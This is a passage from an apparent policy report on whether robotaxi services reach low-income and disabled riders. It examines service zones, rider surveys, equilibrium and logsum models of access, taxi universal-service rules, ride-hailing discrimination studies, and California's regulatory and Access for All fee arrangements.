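The Nashville expansion may have brought in more low-income people than any of the others, because the zoo named in its entry is on Nolensville Pike, the main street of the city's immigrant communities. Companies name attractions in their announcements because riders want to go to them. Readers who judge an expansion by its zoos, golf courses and beaches will tend to think the area is richer than it is.

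In most of these cities, the first zone centers on downtown and the entertainment districts. Because many American cities have poor neighborhoods close to downtown, some low-income residents get service on the first day. Phoenix is the exception. Service there began in the suburbs and took two years to reach the poor neighborhoods near downtown. Zones then expand outward, and whether they reach poorer people depends on which direction the company chooses. In Austin, it took four months to add another poor neighborhood. In Los Angeles, Southeast L.A. still had no service after more than two years, and no date had been announced.

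Five or six cities are enough to show that companies don't always leave poor districts out of their first service areas, and that the poor districts they do leave out aren't always added next. That is too few cities to establish how long poorer districts usually wait for service.

A Houston household could be outside one company's zone and well inside another's. Lambert notes that Tesla's zone there covered about 250 square miles after its October expansion. Waymo's covered 50 in September. A study that traces only Waymo's boundary would therefore overstate how many people have no robotaxi service. A study that counts both zones would have to account for Tesla's smaller fleets, which can leave a large zone thinly served.

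### Who rides

People can live inside a zone without ever booking a ride. In June 2025, Waymo carried about 20.5 percent of ride-hailing trips within its zone in San Francisco, 6 percent in Phoenix, 4 percent in Austin and 2.4 percent in Los Angeles, according to *Shared Roadways Platforms & Benefits* (Truslow and Higgins, 2026), a policy paper from the Eno Center that Lyft helped fund. The paper concludes from fares that people who choose robotaxis are willing and able to pay extra, but finding out who the riders are requires a survey.

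#### Los Angeles County

The most careful local survey is LABarometer, the University of Southern California's standing panel of Los Angeles County residents. Between February and May 2026, 1,280 panelists answered questions about how they get around. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports that 5 percent had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, compared with about 28 percent for Uber, Lyft and similar services. The researchers lend tablets to people without internet access (Daily Trojan, *USC finds new trends in Waymo data*, 2026), so the panel reaches people an ordinary online poll misses.

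Holding other demographic factors constant, adults under 40 were more likely than older people to have used a robotaxi. People with a bachelor's degree were also more likely to have ridden than people without one, even after accounting for household income. This suggests that price is not the only barrier, because otherwise the education gap should mostly disappear among people with equal incomes. Non-Hispanic White and non-Hispanic Black residents were more likely to have ridden than other groups.

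The survey covered the whole county, but most of the county had no service. Kyla Thomas, the sociologist who directs the survey, pointed out that people in some areas couldn't get a Waymo to come to them. A difference in ridership between groups may therefore reflect where people live rather than how keen they are to ride. Suppose that 30 percent of graduates live inside the zone and 15 percent of everyone else do. If one in five people inside the zone has ridden, whatever their education, then 6 percent of graduates and 3 percent of the others will say they have ridden.

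The service area could also explain the result on race. Nearly half of the county's residents are Latino, and Southeast L.A., where there was no service, is overwhelmingly Latino. The published summary doesn't mention any adjustment for living inside the zone. That adjustment would be simple, because the researchers know roughly where their panel members live. The small sample is harder to fix, since 5 percent of 1,280 is only 64 riders, too few to split reliably by both neighborhood and race.

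#### The Bay Area

Surveys of Bay Area riders address other questions. In *Trust in the wild*, Guirado, Oum and colleagues surveyed 811 residents who had encountered driverless cars to measure how much they trusted them. Of these, 376 had been robotaxi passengers and 435 had been pedestrians, cyclists or drivers. Passengers make up 46 percent of the sample because the researchers needed enough of them to compare with the other group, so the figure doesn't measure what share of Bay Area residents ride.

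In June 2024 Waymo published results from a survey of its San Francisco riders. More than half had used the service in the previous couple of months to get to or from a medical appointment, and 36 percent had used it to connect with other transit such as BART, the regional rail system, according to The Robot Report. Both figures suggest that people use the cars for more than nights out. But they are the company's figures, from customers who chose to answer, and they came without any breakdown by income or race, so they don't show whether the riders making these trips were wealthy or poor.

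#### The country as a whole

National surveys find steep differences by income. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report on 8,567 adults who answered in February and March 2026. About 7 percent said they had ridden in an autonomous vehicle:

| Group | Have ridden | Comparison group | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-income households | 12.6% | Lowest-income households | 3.4% |
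| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Ages 25–44 | 12.8% | Ages 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |

These numbers seem too high for a count of robotaxi riders. Seven percent of American adults is nearly 19 million people. Waymo had made 13.8 million trips in California by the end of 2025, many of them for regular customers. Even with several million more trips in Phoenix and elsewhere, and more than one passenger in some cars, there don't seem to have been enough rides for 19 million different people. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), based on a survey from the same February, gives a lower share, but that is still over 13 million people.

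Some respondents were probably thinking of a friend's Tesla that steered itself with a person at the wheel. Owners of such cars tend to be well-off and male, which would inflate the differences the survey reports. The direction of the income gap is still plausible because it fits the fares and the locations of the zones, but its size, nearly four to one, is less reliable.

Batur and Pendyala found the highest rates of robotaxi use in the West, where most service was at the time, and they attribute the income gap partly to deployment in higher-income urban markets. Because the gap also reflects poor people in places without service, such as Mississippi, it can't by itself show whether Waymo leaves out poor residents of Los Angeles.

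#### Wuhan

*From Trial to Deployment* (2025) surveyed people in Wuhan in March 2025, 211 of them online. It also approached people in person to reach groups that online surveys miss. Over 80 percent of the respondents were between 20 and 39, and about 63 percent had degrees. The survey asked which means of transportation people would choose for ten typical trips in the city, so it describes the preferences of a young and educated group and can't show who actually rides in Apollo Go cars.

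### What outsiders can't check

Maps of the service areas show who could book a ride, and surveys show roughly who has taken one. Neither shows what happens when someone in a poor neighborhood inside the zone requests a ride. The companies' trip records would show that, but the versions California publishes are heavily redacted.

Two tracts inside a zone could each have 100 completed trips in a month, even if people made 110 requests in one and 200 in the other. The second tract has much worse service, but a count of completed trips shows no difference. Researchers also need records of failed requests, including the time, the starting tract and the length of the wait. Those records would show whether cars avoid certain neighborhoods at night, or whether riders there wait twice as long and give up. Statewide monthly totals can't show this, because a few neglected tracts barely change a total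 of millions of trips.

Tract counts are useful even without data on failed requests. The San Francisco study used them to rule out the geofence as the main reason for low use in disadvantaged tracts, which no survey has done for Los Angeles.

Companies argue for secrecy because competitors could use detailed records to find the most profitable streets, and because a trip's exact time and place can identify the passenger. A record of an 8 a.m. trip from a particular house to an addiction clinic is sensitive even without a name. Publishing monthly totals by tract, and leaving out tracts with few trips, would solve most of the privacy problem. New York City's taxi records already protect passengers in a similar way by listing pickup and drop-off zones rather than exact locations.

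The commercial argument is weaker for failed requests, because a competitor learns less from seeing where Waymo turns people away than from seeing where it is busy, unless the competitor wants to serve those riders.

Even complete trip records would not show who the service leaves out, because people outside the boundary can't request a ride. The records also would not show the home address or income of the person who booked, and a tract with many pickups may contain a hospital or stadium rather than many residents who ride. Someone would still have to compare the service map with census data and talk to people on both sides of the boundary.

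## What models predict for poorer riders and transit users

In 2026 robotaxis are still fairly scarce and cost about as much as an Uber, so surveys of today's riders can't show what would happen if the cars became cheap and common. Researchers use models to estimate that, and the results differ. A model of San Francisco predicts the largest gains for people with higher incomes, while models of Southern California predict the largest gains for low-income workers.

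### A company, a transit agency and three kinds of rider

The San Francisco model comes from *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network*, by Jing Gao and Sen Li of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. It divides the city into 18 zones, most of them single zip codes. In the model, one company runs all the robotaxis and a public agency runs transit.

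In the model, riders have low, middle or high incomes. For each trip, they can take a robotaxi all the way, take transit, combine the two, or travel another way, such as driving or walking. Each option has a total that combines the fare, the wait, the ride and any walking. Riders usually choose the option with the lowest total, with some randomness because tastes differ.

A dollar matters four times as much to a low-income rider as to a high-income rider, and a minute of waiting matters a quarter as much. When a robotaxi costs $30 an hour to run, a 2.6-mile ride costs about $19, compared with $3 by transit. To save that $16, a low-income rider would wait up to 96 extra minutes, and a high-income rider would wait up to 6.

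The company sets its fares, fleet size and number of idle cars in each zone to maximize profit. Halving the average wait in a zone takes four times as many idle cars. The transit agency sets its fare and service frequency to attract as many riders as possible without losing more than $10,000 an hour.

Each side's best plan depends on what the other does. If the company cuts its fares, the agency loses passengers and may have to run fewer trains, which sends more people to the company. Gao and Li find the company's best plan for a given transit service, then the agency's best reply, and repeat these steps until they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own plan alone.

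The company's problem is complicated enough that a computer might find a good plan but miss a better one. Gao and Li therefore calculated an upper limit on the profit. The company's plan made a profit of $95,563 an hour and the limit was $97,283, so the plan was within about 2 percent of the best possible.

When each car costs $30 an hour, roughly what ride-hailing drivers earned, the model produces fares and transit use close to San Francisco's at the time. The researchers then lowered the hourly cost to simulate driverless cars getting cheaper.

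### Measuring inequality with the Theil index

Gao and Li measure inequality with the *Theil index*, which economists also use for incomes:

*T* = (1/*N*) Σ (*x*/*μ*) ln(*x*/*μ*)

Here *N* is the number of people, *x* is one person's access to transportation and *μ* is the average access. The index is zero when everyone has the same access, and it rises as differences in access grow relative to the average.

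Suppose that a poorer person has access of 1 and a richer person has 2. The average is 1.5, so the index is ½ × (0.667 × ln 0.667 + 1.333 × ln 1.333), or about 0.057. Now robotaxis arrive and both people gain:

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Average | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.057 |
| After | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.95 | 0.098 |

The index rises by more than 70 percent although nobody is worse off. A higher index therefore doesn't show that robotaxis have harmed anyone.

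The index also splits into two parts. The spatial part measures differences between zones within the same income class, and the social part measures differences between class averages.

In the San Francisco model, access is the value a person can expect from their best option, after subtracting its costs. The values are negative because every trip costs something, and this affects the index. If two people's trips cost 24 and 20, and robotaxis cut both by 4, the index rises from 0.0041 to 0.0062 even though the gap is still 4. This arithmetic could explain some of the rise in the model, but it can't explain all of the social gap, because low-income riders also gained less in absolute terms.

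### What happens as the cars get cheaper

As the hourly cost of a car falls, the company lowers its fares, buys more cars and makes more profit. Average access improves, but both parts of the Theil index, a measure of inequality, rise.

The spatial gap widens because the company adds most of its idle cars in the center, where each one shortens the wait for more people.

The social gap widens because low-income riders hardly change how they travel. More than half of them take transit, and over a third walk, cycle or use some other option. Even the lower robotaxi fares are high for them. Many middle-income riders leave transit, and robotaxis eventually become more popular with them than transit. Most high-income riders switch from options such as driving.

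In Gao and Li's model, a drop in the cost of running a robotaxi raises transit ridership as long as that cost stays above $36 an hour, because more people take a robotaxi to a station. Below $36, so many people ride all the way by robotaxi that transit loses passengers. The transit agency then runs most lines less often and raises fares. Gao and Li describe these effects as small, so the gap between richer and poorer people widens mostly because richer people gain more, rather than because transit gets much worse.

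### Two policies to narrow the gaps

Gao and Li tested two policies with cars that cost $20 an hour.

#### A limit on waiting times

Under a minimum service level, the average wait in every zone must stay below a limit. A loose limit changes nothing because the company already meets it. A tighter limit forces the company to keep more idle cars in quiet zones. If a zone has 5 idle cars, halving the wait takes 15 more, which cost $300 an hour whether or not anyone rides. The company's profit falls, and it raises its average fare to recover some of the money.

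The spatial gap narrows because waits in the outer zones get closer to waits in the center. The social gap widens because robotaxi riders in the outer zones are mostly richer. They get a car sooner, while their low-income neighbors, who could rarely afford the fare before, now face a higher one. As the limit gets stricter, the total index falls at first and then rises.

Transit gains slightly from the limit, because more people in the outer zones can get a robotaxi to a station. The agency responds with more frequent service and a slightly lower fare.

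The results depend heavily on how freely the company can raise fares. Gao and Li did not combine the waiting limit with a cap on fares. A cap might have protected low-income riders, or it might have led the company to run fewer cars in the center.

#### A tax that pays for transit

The other policy taxes every robotaxi ride and spends all the money on transit discounts for low-income people starting trips in the outer zones. Because few trips qualify, a small tax can pay for a large discount. If there were ten taxed rides for every discounted trip, a 50-cent tax would fund a $5 discount.

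A moderate discount narrows both gaps because the money goes to poor people who live far from the best service. The company raises fares and cuts idle cars, mainly in the center. It keeps most of its cars in the outer zones because the discount also applies to trips that combine a robotaxi with transit, which brings it some customers there.

Transit ridership rises until the discount reaches $5.60 a trip and then falls, because by that point the tax has made robotaxis so much worse that many middle- and high-income people in the center stop taking them to the station. Both gaps widen again when the discount is too high. The Theil index measures inequality regardless of who is better off, so it would also rise if discounted riders overtook everyone else, which a city that wanted to help poorer people might not mind.

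A city probably could not offer a $5.60 discount on ordinary transit trips. At the model's starting fare of $1.15 a mile, a 2.6-mile trip costs about $3, so the city would be paying people to ride. On a trip that combines transit with a robotaxi, however, the rest of the discount could go toward the robotaxi fare. The city would also need to know which riders have low incomes, and the model assumes it does.

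### Why poorer workers gain more in Southern California

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, reached a more hopeful result when they studied how robotaxis would improve people's access to jobs (Ahmed, Hyland and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying the employment accessibility benefits of shared automated vehicle mobility services*). They used a 2012 travel survey of a six-county region that includes Los Angeles to estimate how workers choose where to work and how to get there. They then applied these estimates to a simulated population of workers, with and without robotaxis.

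Their measure of access is the *logsum*, which puts a dollar value on having a set of options. Each option gets a score *V* that falls as it becomes slower or more expensive. The value of the whole set, apart from a constant that cancels out in comparisons, is:

(1/*α*) × ln(Σ e^*V*)

Here *α*, which the researchers estimated at 0.088, is how much one extra dollar of cost lowers a score. If a worker has only one way to get to a job and gains a second that is equally good, the logsum rises by ln(2)/0.088, or $7.88 a trip. The second option has value even though it is no better on average, because it will suit some workers better than the first.

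In the full model, the researchers multiply this kind of gain by a weight for how much the commute affects a worker's choice of workplace. The median gains per commute trip were:

| Worker class | Weight | Median gain per trip |
|---|---|---|
| High income and education | 0.371 | $6.34 |
| Middle income | 0.427 | $6.86 |
| Low income and education | 0.554 | $8.48 |
| Young | 0.618 | $9.09 |

Low-income workers gain more because the commute has more weight in their choice of job, not because the robotaxi improves their commute more. Dividing each gain by its weight reverses the order, giving roughly $17 for the high-income class and $15 for the low-income class.

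A later paper from the same project, *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, compared more groups of simulated workers. Hyland and Ahmed (2023) summarize it in *Robo-Taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, Especially Among Low-Income Households* and put the average gain at around $500 a year per worker, which is not comparable with the earlier amounts per trip. Low-income workers gained more on average than middle- and high-income workers, and Black and Hispanic workers gained more than White and Asian workers.

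Workers in households without a car had the largest gains, but their gains varied a lot. Hyland and Ahmed think this group includes both people who chose to live without a car near good transit and people who can't afford one and have few other ways to reach a job.

#### When poor workers gain more but poor neighborhoods gain less

In the 2020 study's map of Los Angeles, low-income census tracts gained less than high-income ones, even though low-income workers gained more than high-income workers. This is because poorer tracts in the city tend to be dense, with jobs nearby and better transit, so a new way to travel adds less there than in spread-out places where walking is impractical and buses are rare.

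An invented example with two tracts of 100 workers each shows how both results can be true:

| | Low-income workers | Their gain | High-income workers | Their gain | Average gain in the tract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded, poorer tract | 70 | $7 | 30 | $5 | $6.40 |
| Spread-out, richer tract | 20 | $10 | 80 | $8 | $8.40 |

Of the two tracts, the poorer one gains $2 less on average, but within each tract low-income workers gain $2 more than high-income workers. Across both tracts, low-income workers gain about $7.67 and high-income workers about $7.18. Someone who saw only the tract averages would wrongly conclude that robotaxis favor the rich, an error called the ecological fallacy. *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility* found that this error reverses the result for both income and age.

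### Where the disagreement comes from

The San Francisco and Southern California models start from very different assumptions:

| | San Francisco model | Southern California model (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fare | $9.60 plus $3.61 a mile at first, then falling as cars get cheaper | 30 cents a mile |
| Who sets the fare | A company that wants the highest profit | The researchers |
| Wait for a car | Depends on where the company keeps idle cars | 5 minutes everywhere |
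| Transit | The agency changes its fares and schedules | Stays the same |
| Value of an hour spent riding | $3 to a low-income rider, $52 to a high-income rider | About $20 to everyone |
| Who is counted | People making trips in places where ride-hailing is common | Workers commuting at rush hour |

The fare is probably the most important difference. At the Southern California price of 30 cents a mile, a 10-mile commute costs $3, about the same as a bus ride. At the San Francisco model's starting fare, it costs $45.70. Obi found an average Waymo fare of $19.69 in the Bay Area, which would cover more than 65 miles at the Southern California price. When Ahmed and colleagues raised the price from 10 to 50 cents a mile, the high-income group's gain fell from $7.35 to $5.46 a trip. Even 50 cents a mile is far below what any robotaxi company charges now.

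In the Southern California model, a dollar also matters equally to everyone, so a $20 fare discourages a cleaner no more than a lawyer with the same commute. That makes little difference when a ride costs $3 but would make a large difference at current fares. Gao and Li avoided measuring access in dollars because it can distort comparisons between income classes. With their numbers, the same improvement would be worth 33 cents to a low-income rider and $1.33 to a high-income one. Using one conversion rate for everyone avoids that distortion but leaves out how much more a high fare hurts someone with little money.

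Neither model has a service boundary. In the San Francisco model, outer zones get fewer cars but stay open, and in the Southern California model, every worker can get a ride. Ahmed and colleagues also tried waits of 3 to 10 minutes, depending on population density, and overall gains rose by about 2 percent. But even a 10-minute wait is much better than having no service, as was the case in Southeast L.A. in mid-2026.

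The 2020 figures give a rough idea of how much a service boundary would matter. A typical low-income worker gains $8.48 with service and nothing without it, while a typical high-income worker gains $6.34 with service. If every high-income worker had service, low-income workers would gain less on average unless at least about 75 percent of them had it too.

How transit agencies respond to losing riders matters less than one might expect. In the Southern California model, buses and trains run as before however many passengers they lose, so robotaxis only add to workers' options and no worker can lose access. In the San Francisco model, the agency cuts service, which can leave low-income riders worse off, but those cuts were modest.

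The models also differ on whether robotaxis would bring people to transit. Ahmed and colleagues found that direct rides alone provided at least 98 percent of the total gain, while using robotaxis only to reach transit provided less than 4 percent. At 30 cents a mile, few commuters have a reason to switch to transit partway through the trip. In the San Francisco model, robotaxis help transit when they are too expensive for the whole trip but affordable for the ride to the station.

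#### Who is missing from the models

The Southern California model counts only people with jobs, so it doesn't cover retired people, or trips to a clinic or a supermarket. The San Francisco model covers more kinds of trips but is based on places where people already used ride-hailing. Gao and Li removed several zip codes with very few such rides, including 94134, which contains Visitacion Valley, one of the city's poorer neighborhoods. If people there took few rides because they couldn't afford them, the model leaves out some of the people it is meant to study.

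The San Francisco model also assumes that 40 percent of people in the outer zones have low incomes, compared with 20 percent in the center. But Chinatown and the Tenderloin are poor neighborhoods in the center, and the outer zones include wealthy Noe Valley. If more poor people live in the center than the model assumes, a company that concentrates its cars there is less unfair to them than the model suggests.

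The model's transit system is also simplified, with five rail lines and three rapid bus lines but none of the ordinary buses that many low-income people ride. Riders in the model pay by the mile, whereas San Francisco's buses charge a flat fare. A 6-mile trip from the edge of the city costs almost $7 in the model but about $3 in reality. This probably makes the model's outer neighborhoods look more isolated than they are.

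Ahmed and colleagues estimated the preferences in their Southern California model from the choices of thousands of real workers, while Gao and Li chose many of the preferences in their San Francisco model to make its totals match the city's. But the San Francisco model includes a company that sets its own fares and decides where to put its cars, as Waymo does, so it is the better guide to what a company would do without regulation. The Southern California model shows how much low-income workers could gain from a service that reached everyone at about the price of a bus ride.

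### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer work shows how much the result depends on who plans the service. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (Ng, Raymer and colleagues, 2025) models greater Chicago with a public planner instead of a profit-seeking company. The planner redesigns the bus network and uses shared driverless cars to carry people to stations or directly between zones.

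In the first run, the planner minimized the total cost to travelers and operators, and the poorest income group could reach 2 percent fewer jobs within 45 minutes than the richest. The second run gave more weight to travelers' time in low-income zones, so that an hour counted twice as much in a zone with half the average income. The poorest group could then reach 5 percent more jobs than the richest. Average access hardly changed, although the richest group could reach fewer jobs within 45 minutes than in the first run.

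Driverless cars contributed little to the average improvement. The following figures are for the plan that minimized total cost:

| Chicago scenario | Average share of the region's jobs within 45 minutes |
|---|---|
| Current transit | 1.9% |
| Redesigned buses | 12.2% |
| Redesigned buses and driverless cars | 12.3% |
| The same, plus $15 billion for rail and rapid buses | 12.3% |
| Driving | 44.6% |

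Nearly all the gain came from the new bus network. Part of that gain may not be real, because the figure for current transit comes from a different source than the planner's simplified network. The comparison between the redesigned networks is more reliable and shows almost no difference on average. The cars did help some places, particularly suburbs with little transit, but many of those suburbs are well-off, so the plan that minimized cost left the poorest group slightly behind.

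Ng and colleagues also held demand fixed. They counted only trips that people already made by transit or taxi, so nobody in their model gives up a car or starts traveling because service improves. Their results can't show whether a better network would bring new riders to transit.

Dispatching software can also affect poorer riders, even where a company has plenty of cars. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review of research on managing driverless fleets, notes that algorithms without an equity goal favor trips that earn more in less time. Most of the equity research it found measures the effects of such algorithms rather than designing fairer ones. More recent work, such as *Justice-informed Planning of Intermodal Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems under Operational Constraints* (2026), has begun to include fairness from the start.

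*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) challenges the kind of equilibrium that the San Francisco model uses. A company and a transit agency would reach it only if they predicted each other's behavior correctly and settled on exactly the same outcome, which seems unlikely in a complicated real market. There may also be several equilibria. A subsidy that looks good in one might do badly in another, so a city would need to check them all.

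Gao and Li partly dealt with this problem. They started their calculation from different points and reached the same equilibrium each time, which makes a second one less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also allowed for a company that accepts slightly less than the maximum profit. The newer paper proposes that a city look for an arrangement that neither operator would gain by abandoning on its own, and design its subsidies around it. For a tax like the one in the San Francisco model, this would mean choosing a rate that still works if the company or the agency responds somewhat differently than the model predicts.

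## Universal-service rules and how well they have worked

In Gao and Li's model of San Francisco, a limit on waiting times helped the outer neighborhoods but raised fares. American cities also have real experience with universal-service rules, because they required taxis to serve everyone for most of the twentieth century.

### The taxi bargain

A typical city issued a limited number of taxi licenses and set the fare. In return, taxis had to carry any passenger to any address in the city. Smith and Wansley give a separate reason for each rule. Limiting the number of taxis reduced congestion and protected drivers' pay. Fixed fares helped people hailing a cab on the street, who had no way to compare prices. The duty to serve was supposed to give everyone a ride, whatever their race, income or neighborhood.

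Together the rules were also supposed to create a cross-subsidy. Suppose a taxi company makes $2 on each downtown trip and loses $4 on each trip to the outskirts. With 100 downtown trips and 40 to the outskirts, it makes $40 a day. If a rival with no duty to serve the outskirts takes half the downtown trips, the first company loses $60 a day. It then has to raise its fares, neglect the outskirts or close. Economists call the rival's strategy *cream-skimming*, and the limit on licenses was meant to prevent it.

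Critics accused Uber and Lyft early on of cream-skimming, or serving only the most profitable riders. In many states, the two companies bypassed cities by asking legislatures for a new legal category with no cap on the number of cars and no fixed fares. Taxis often remained under the old rules but lost many of the customers whose fares had covered the cost of following them.

Deregulating taxis has a poor record too. Many American cities deregulated them in the 1960s, 70s and 80s, and found that fares rose and service got worse. Most of the large ones brought regulation back.

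### Why drivers could skip the unprofitable trips

The bargain depended on one company making both the profitable and the unprofitable trips, but many drivers rented a cab for a shift and kept the fares. These drivers saved money by refusing trips to the outskirts, and the license owner collected the same rent either way. Smith and Wansley mention the many Brooklyn residents who have hailed a cab in Manhattan and had the driver leave after hearing their address.

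Drivers could also obey the rule and still avoid most of the city, because it required them to accept any destination but not to look for passengers in quiet neighborhoods. Location records from New York's yellow cabs showed that about 95 percent of pickups were in the busier part of Manhattan or at the airports, though most New Yorkers lived elsewhere. In 2013 the city introduced green taxis, which could not pick up people on the street in that part of Manhattan. They did well for about two years and then lost most of their business as Uber and Lyft grew.

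The best-known test of whether taxis treat riders differently by race is a Los Angeles study that transportation researcher Anne Brown published in 2018. She had riders of different races request trips from taxis, Uber and Lyft. Taxis were 73 percent more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white riders. Black riders also waited 6 to 15 minutes longer for a taxi, but less than two minutes longer for an Uber or Lyft.

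Ride-hailing did worse in other cities. For *Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (2016), Ge, Knittel and colleagues arranged nearly 1,500 rides in Seattle and Boston. In Seattle, Black riders waited up to 35 percent longer. In Boston, Uber drivers canceled more than twice as often on riders whose names sounded African American. Uber showed drivers the name only after they accepted, so a driver who wanted to discriminate had to cancel. In *When Transparency Fails* (2021), Mejia and Parker found a similar pattern of cancellations in Washington, DC.

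In Los Angeles, taxis had an older and stricter duty to carry everyone than the lightly regulated Uber and Lyft, but treated Black riders worse. Records probably explain part of this. Uber and Lyft know which driver canceled on whom, and a driver who does it too often can lose access to the app. A city usually learned about a taxi refusal only if the passenger complained. New York sent out undercover inspectors in 1999, after the actor Danny Glover complained about cabs that would not take him, but few cities did this routinely. Records help only if somebody acts on them, though, and Uber drivers still often refuse guide dogs even though the company has records.

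Robotaxis fix two weaknesses of universal-service rules for taxis. They have no driver who can refuse a trip after hearing the address, and the same company collects the profits downtown and bears the losses on the outskirts, so the profits could subsidize the losses as intended. But a robotaxi company can refuse a whole neighborhood at once by leaving it out of its service area, which no taxi driver could do.

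### California's goals without targets

When the CPUC wrote its rules for paid robotaxi service in November 2020, it adopted goals as well as safety requirements. Under these goals, robotaxis should benefit all of California's communities, including people with disabilities, and improve transportation options, particularly in low-income and disadvantaged communities. The commission set no numerical targets, such as a minimum share of trips in poorer neighborhoods or a maximum wait for an accessible van. The San Francisco study found fewer robotaxi trips in disadvantaged tracts, but without targets the CPUC has no set standard for judging whether a company has failed to meet the goals.

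In its 2020 decision, the CPUC promised a later rulemaking in which it would study the companies' data and revise its rules. It opened that rulemaking on August 28, 2025. In its announcement, the CPUC (2025) called the rulemaking a step toward "safe, equitable, and transparent deployment," but the topics it listed were driver-assistance systems, partnerships with other carriers, privately owned driverless cars, shared rides, airports and children riding alone. In its draft of the opening order, the CPUC asked the parties dozens of questions. It mentioned accessibility as one example of what a safety plan for a purpose-built robotaxi might cover, and equity as one of several complications if Uber dispatched privately owned driverless cars.

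Matthew Baker, the commissioner in charge, listed four priorities at the first hearing in January 2026: passenger safety, cooperation with other agencies, rules that can change with the technology, and efficient regulation. According to the transcript, the CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), he wanted to settle a "discrete set of issues" and close the case, in contrast to the previous case, which took more than a dozen years.

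Most of the disputes in Baker's September 2026 proposal are about what companies must disclose and who can restore a suspended permit. Waymo wanted CPUC staff to be able to do so. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Santa Monica and the unions generally wanted the commissioners to decide, and the unions also wanted local agencies to approve. Los Angeles, the unions and San Francisco's taxi drivers wanted data on airport trips, which Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla opposed. On both points the proposal was closer to the companies' position. It put off larger decisions about purpose-built vehicles for lack of data. A company that adds one would have to tell passengers about it and update its safety plan, but the vehicle would not need a ramp.

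Some disabled residents have turned to their cities instead. In *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (March 2026), the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board, which advises the city, urged officials to regulate Waymo's arrival on behalf of disabled and older people. It was concerned about wheelchair users, people who can't use a ride-hailing app on their own, and people who need someone's help to travel safely. San Diego can't set such rules for robotaxis, so the board's best hope is that the city will press the board's case at the CPUC.

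### The Access for All fee

California funds accessible rides from Uber and Lyft through the TNC Access for All Act, a 2018 law that makes ride-hailing companies collect a fee on every trip that starts in the state. The law set a minimum of five cents, the figure Smith and Wansley give, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) chose ten cents in June 2019, according to its *Decision Closing Proceeding* (2026).

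A company can keep some or all of the money, as an *offset*, if it spends it on wheelchair-accessible vehicles. In August 2026, for example, Uber asked to subtract its April through June spending on accessible service from the fees it owed for those months, county by county (*Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement*, 2026). To qualify for an offset, a company has to meet standards for response times and completed trips. If its accessible service is good enough, it can also get an *exemption* and stop charging the fee. The dispute over counting only completed trips was about these exemptions.

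The rest goes to a state fund that pays for accessible rides through local agencies. Each area receives money in proportion to the fees collected there, according to SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's local agency for the fund. That favors places where Uber is already busy. A county with 10 million trips a year would generate $1 million before offsets, while a rural county with 50,000 trips would generate $5,000. At the rate Uber's contractor quoted in New Orleans, $5,000 would pay for a van and driver for about 96 hours.

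#### What the money has bought

By February 2025 the CPUC had awarded $35.7 million to local programs, including $12.4 million for the 2024–25 funding year, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1532* (2025). Accessible rides from ride-hailing companies had become cheaper to provide while more people requested them, but they still cost more and took longer to arrive than ordinary rides.

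The local programs received an average of 9,097 ride requests a quarter between mid-2023 and mid-2024, or about 100 a day in a state of 39 million people. If requests stayed at that level, $12.4 million a year would be about $340 per request. Some of the money may have paid for vans that will run for years, so the cost per ride could be lower. But the figure is close enough to the New Orleans quote of $400 a ride to suggest that the quote was not absurd.

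The program was due to end on January 1, 2026. In the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), supporters warned that without it, ride-hailing companies might not provide accessible service at all. That was a reasonable fear, given Lyft's record elsewhere. Nobody registered opposition, the Assembly passed the extension 65 to 1, and the program now runs until January 1, 2032.

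#### Do robotaxis pay it?

The fee almost certainly doesn't apply to robotaxi trips. It covers transportation network companies, which California law defines as businesses that connect passengers with drivers who use their own vehicles. Smith and Wansley explain that the CPUC had to license robotaxi companies under the broader category of charter-party carriers because their cars have no drivers. The legislature can include robotaxis when it wants to, as it did by name in the law that lets San Francisco tax ride-hailing trips.

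A robotaxi ride booked through Uber would be a harder case, because Uber is a transportation network company but the car would have no driver. The CPUC has asked the parties to its rulemaking how to treat such partnerships, but mainly with regard to safety and data reporting.

At a fee of ten cents a trip, Waymo would have owed about $370,000 for its 3.7 million California trips in the last quarter of 2025, or around $1.5 million a year at that pace. The annual figure is about an eighth of what the CPUC awarded to local programs for 2024–25. Waymo pays for accessible vans in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so an offset might reduce the amount owed, but nobody currently checks those vans against the fee program's standards.

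As riders switch from Uber to Waymo, the fund shrinks. The simplest fix would be to have the legislature extend the fee to every prearranged ride, with or without a driver. The program has already moved toward treating different kinds of vehicles alike. In 2025 Uber asked the CPUC to let taxis and charter carriers provide accessible rides through its app, and SFMTA's *Joint Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2025) supported a proposed decision to allow it. San Francisco expected the change to increase accessible rides, but promised to watch for worse service to people who already depend on the city's ramp taxis.

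### What a service mandate would have to measure

California, Arizona and Nevada don't require a robotaxi company to cover a minimum share of residents or to keep wait times below a limit, and no other government seems to either. A legislature could design such a rule in several ways, but a company could comply with any of them without giving many people a ride.

| Design | What regulators would measure | How a company could comply on paper |
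|---|---|---|
| Minimum coverage | Share of residents, and of poor residents, who live inside the zone | Extend the zone but send hardly any cars |
| Limit on waiting times | Wait for every request, by neighborhood and hour | Turn down requests that would take too long |
| Accessible share of the fleet | Hours that cars with ramps are available, and wheelchair requests served | Buy the vehicles and leave them at the depot |
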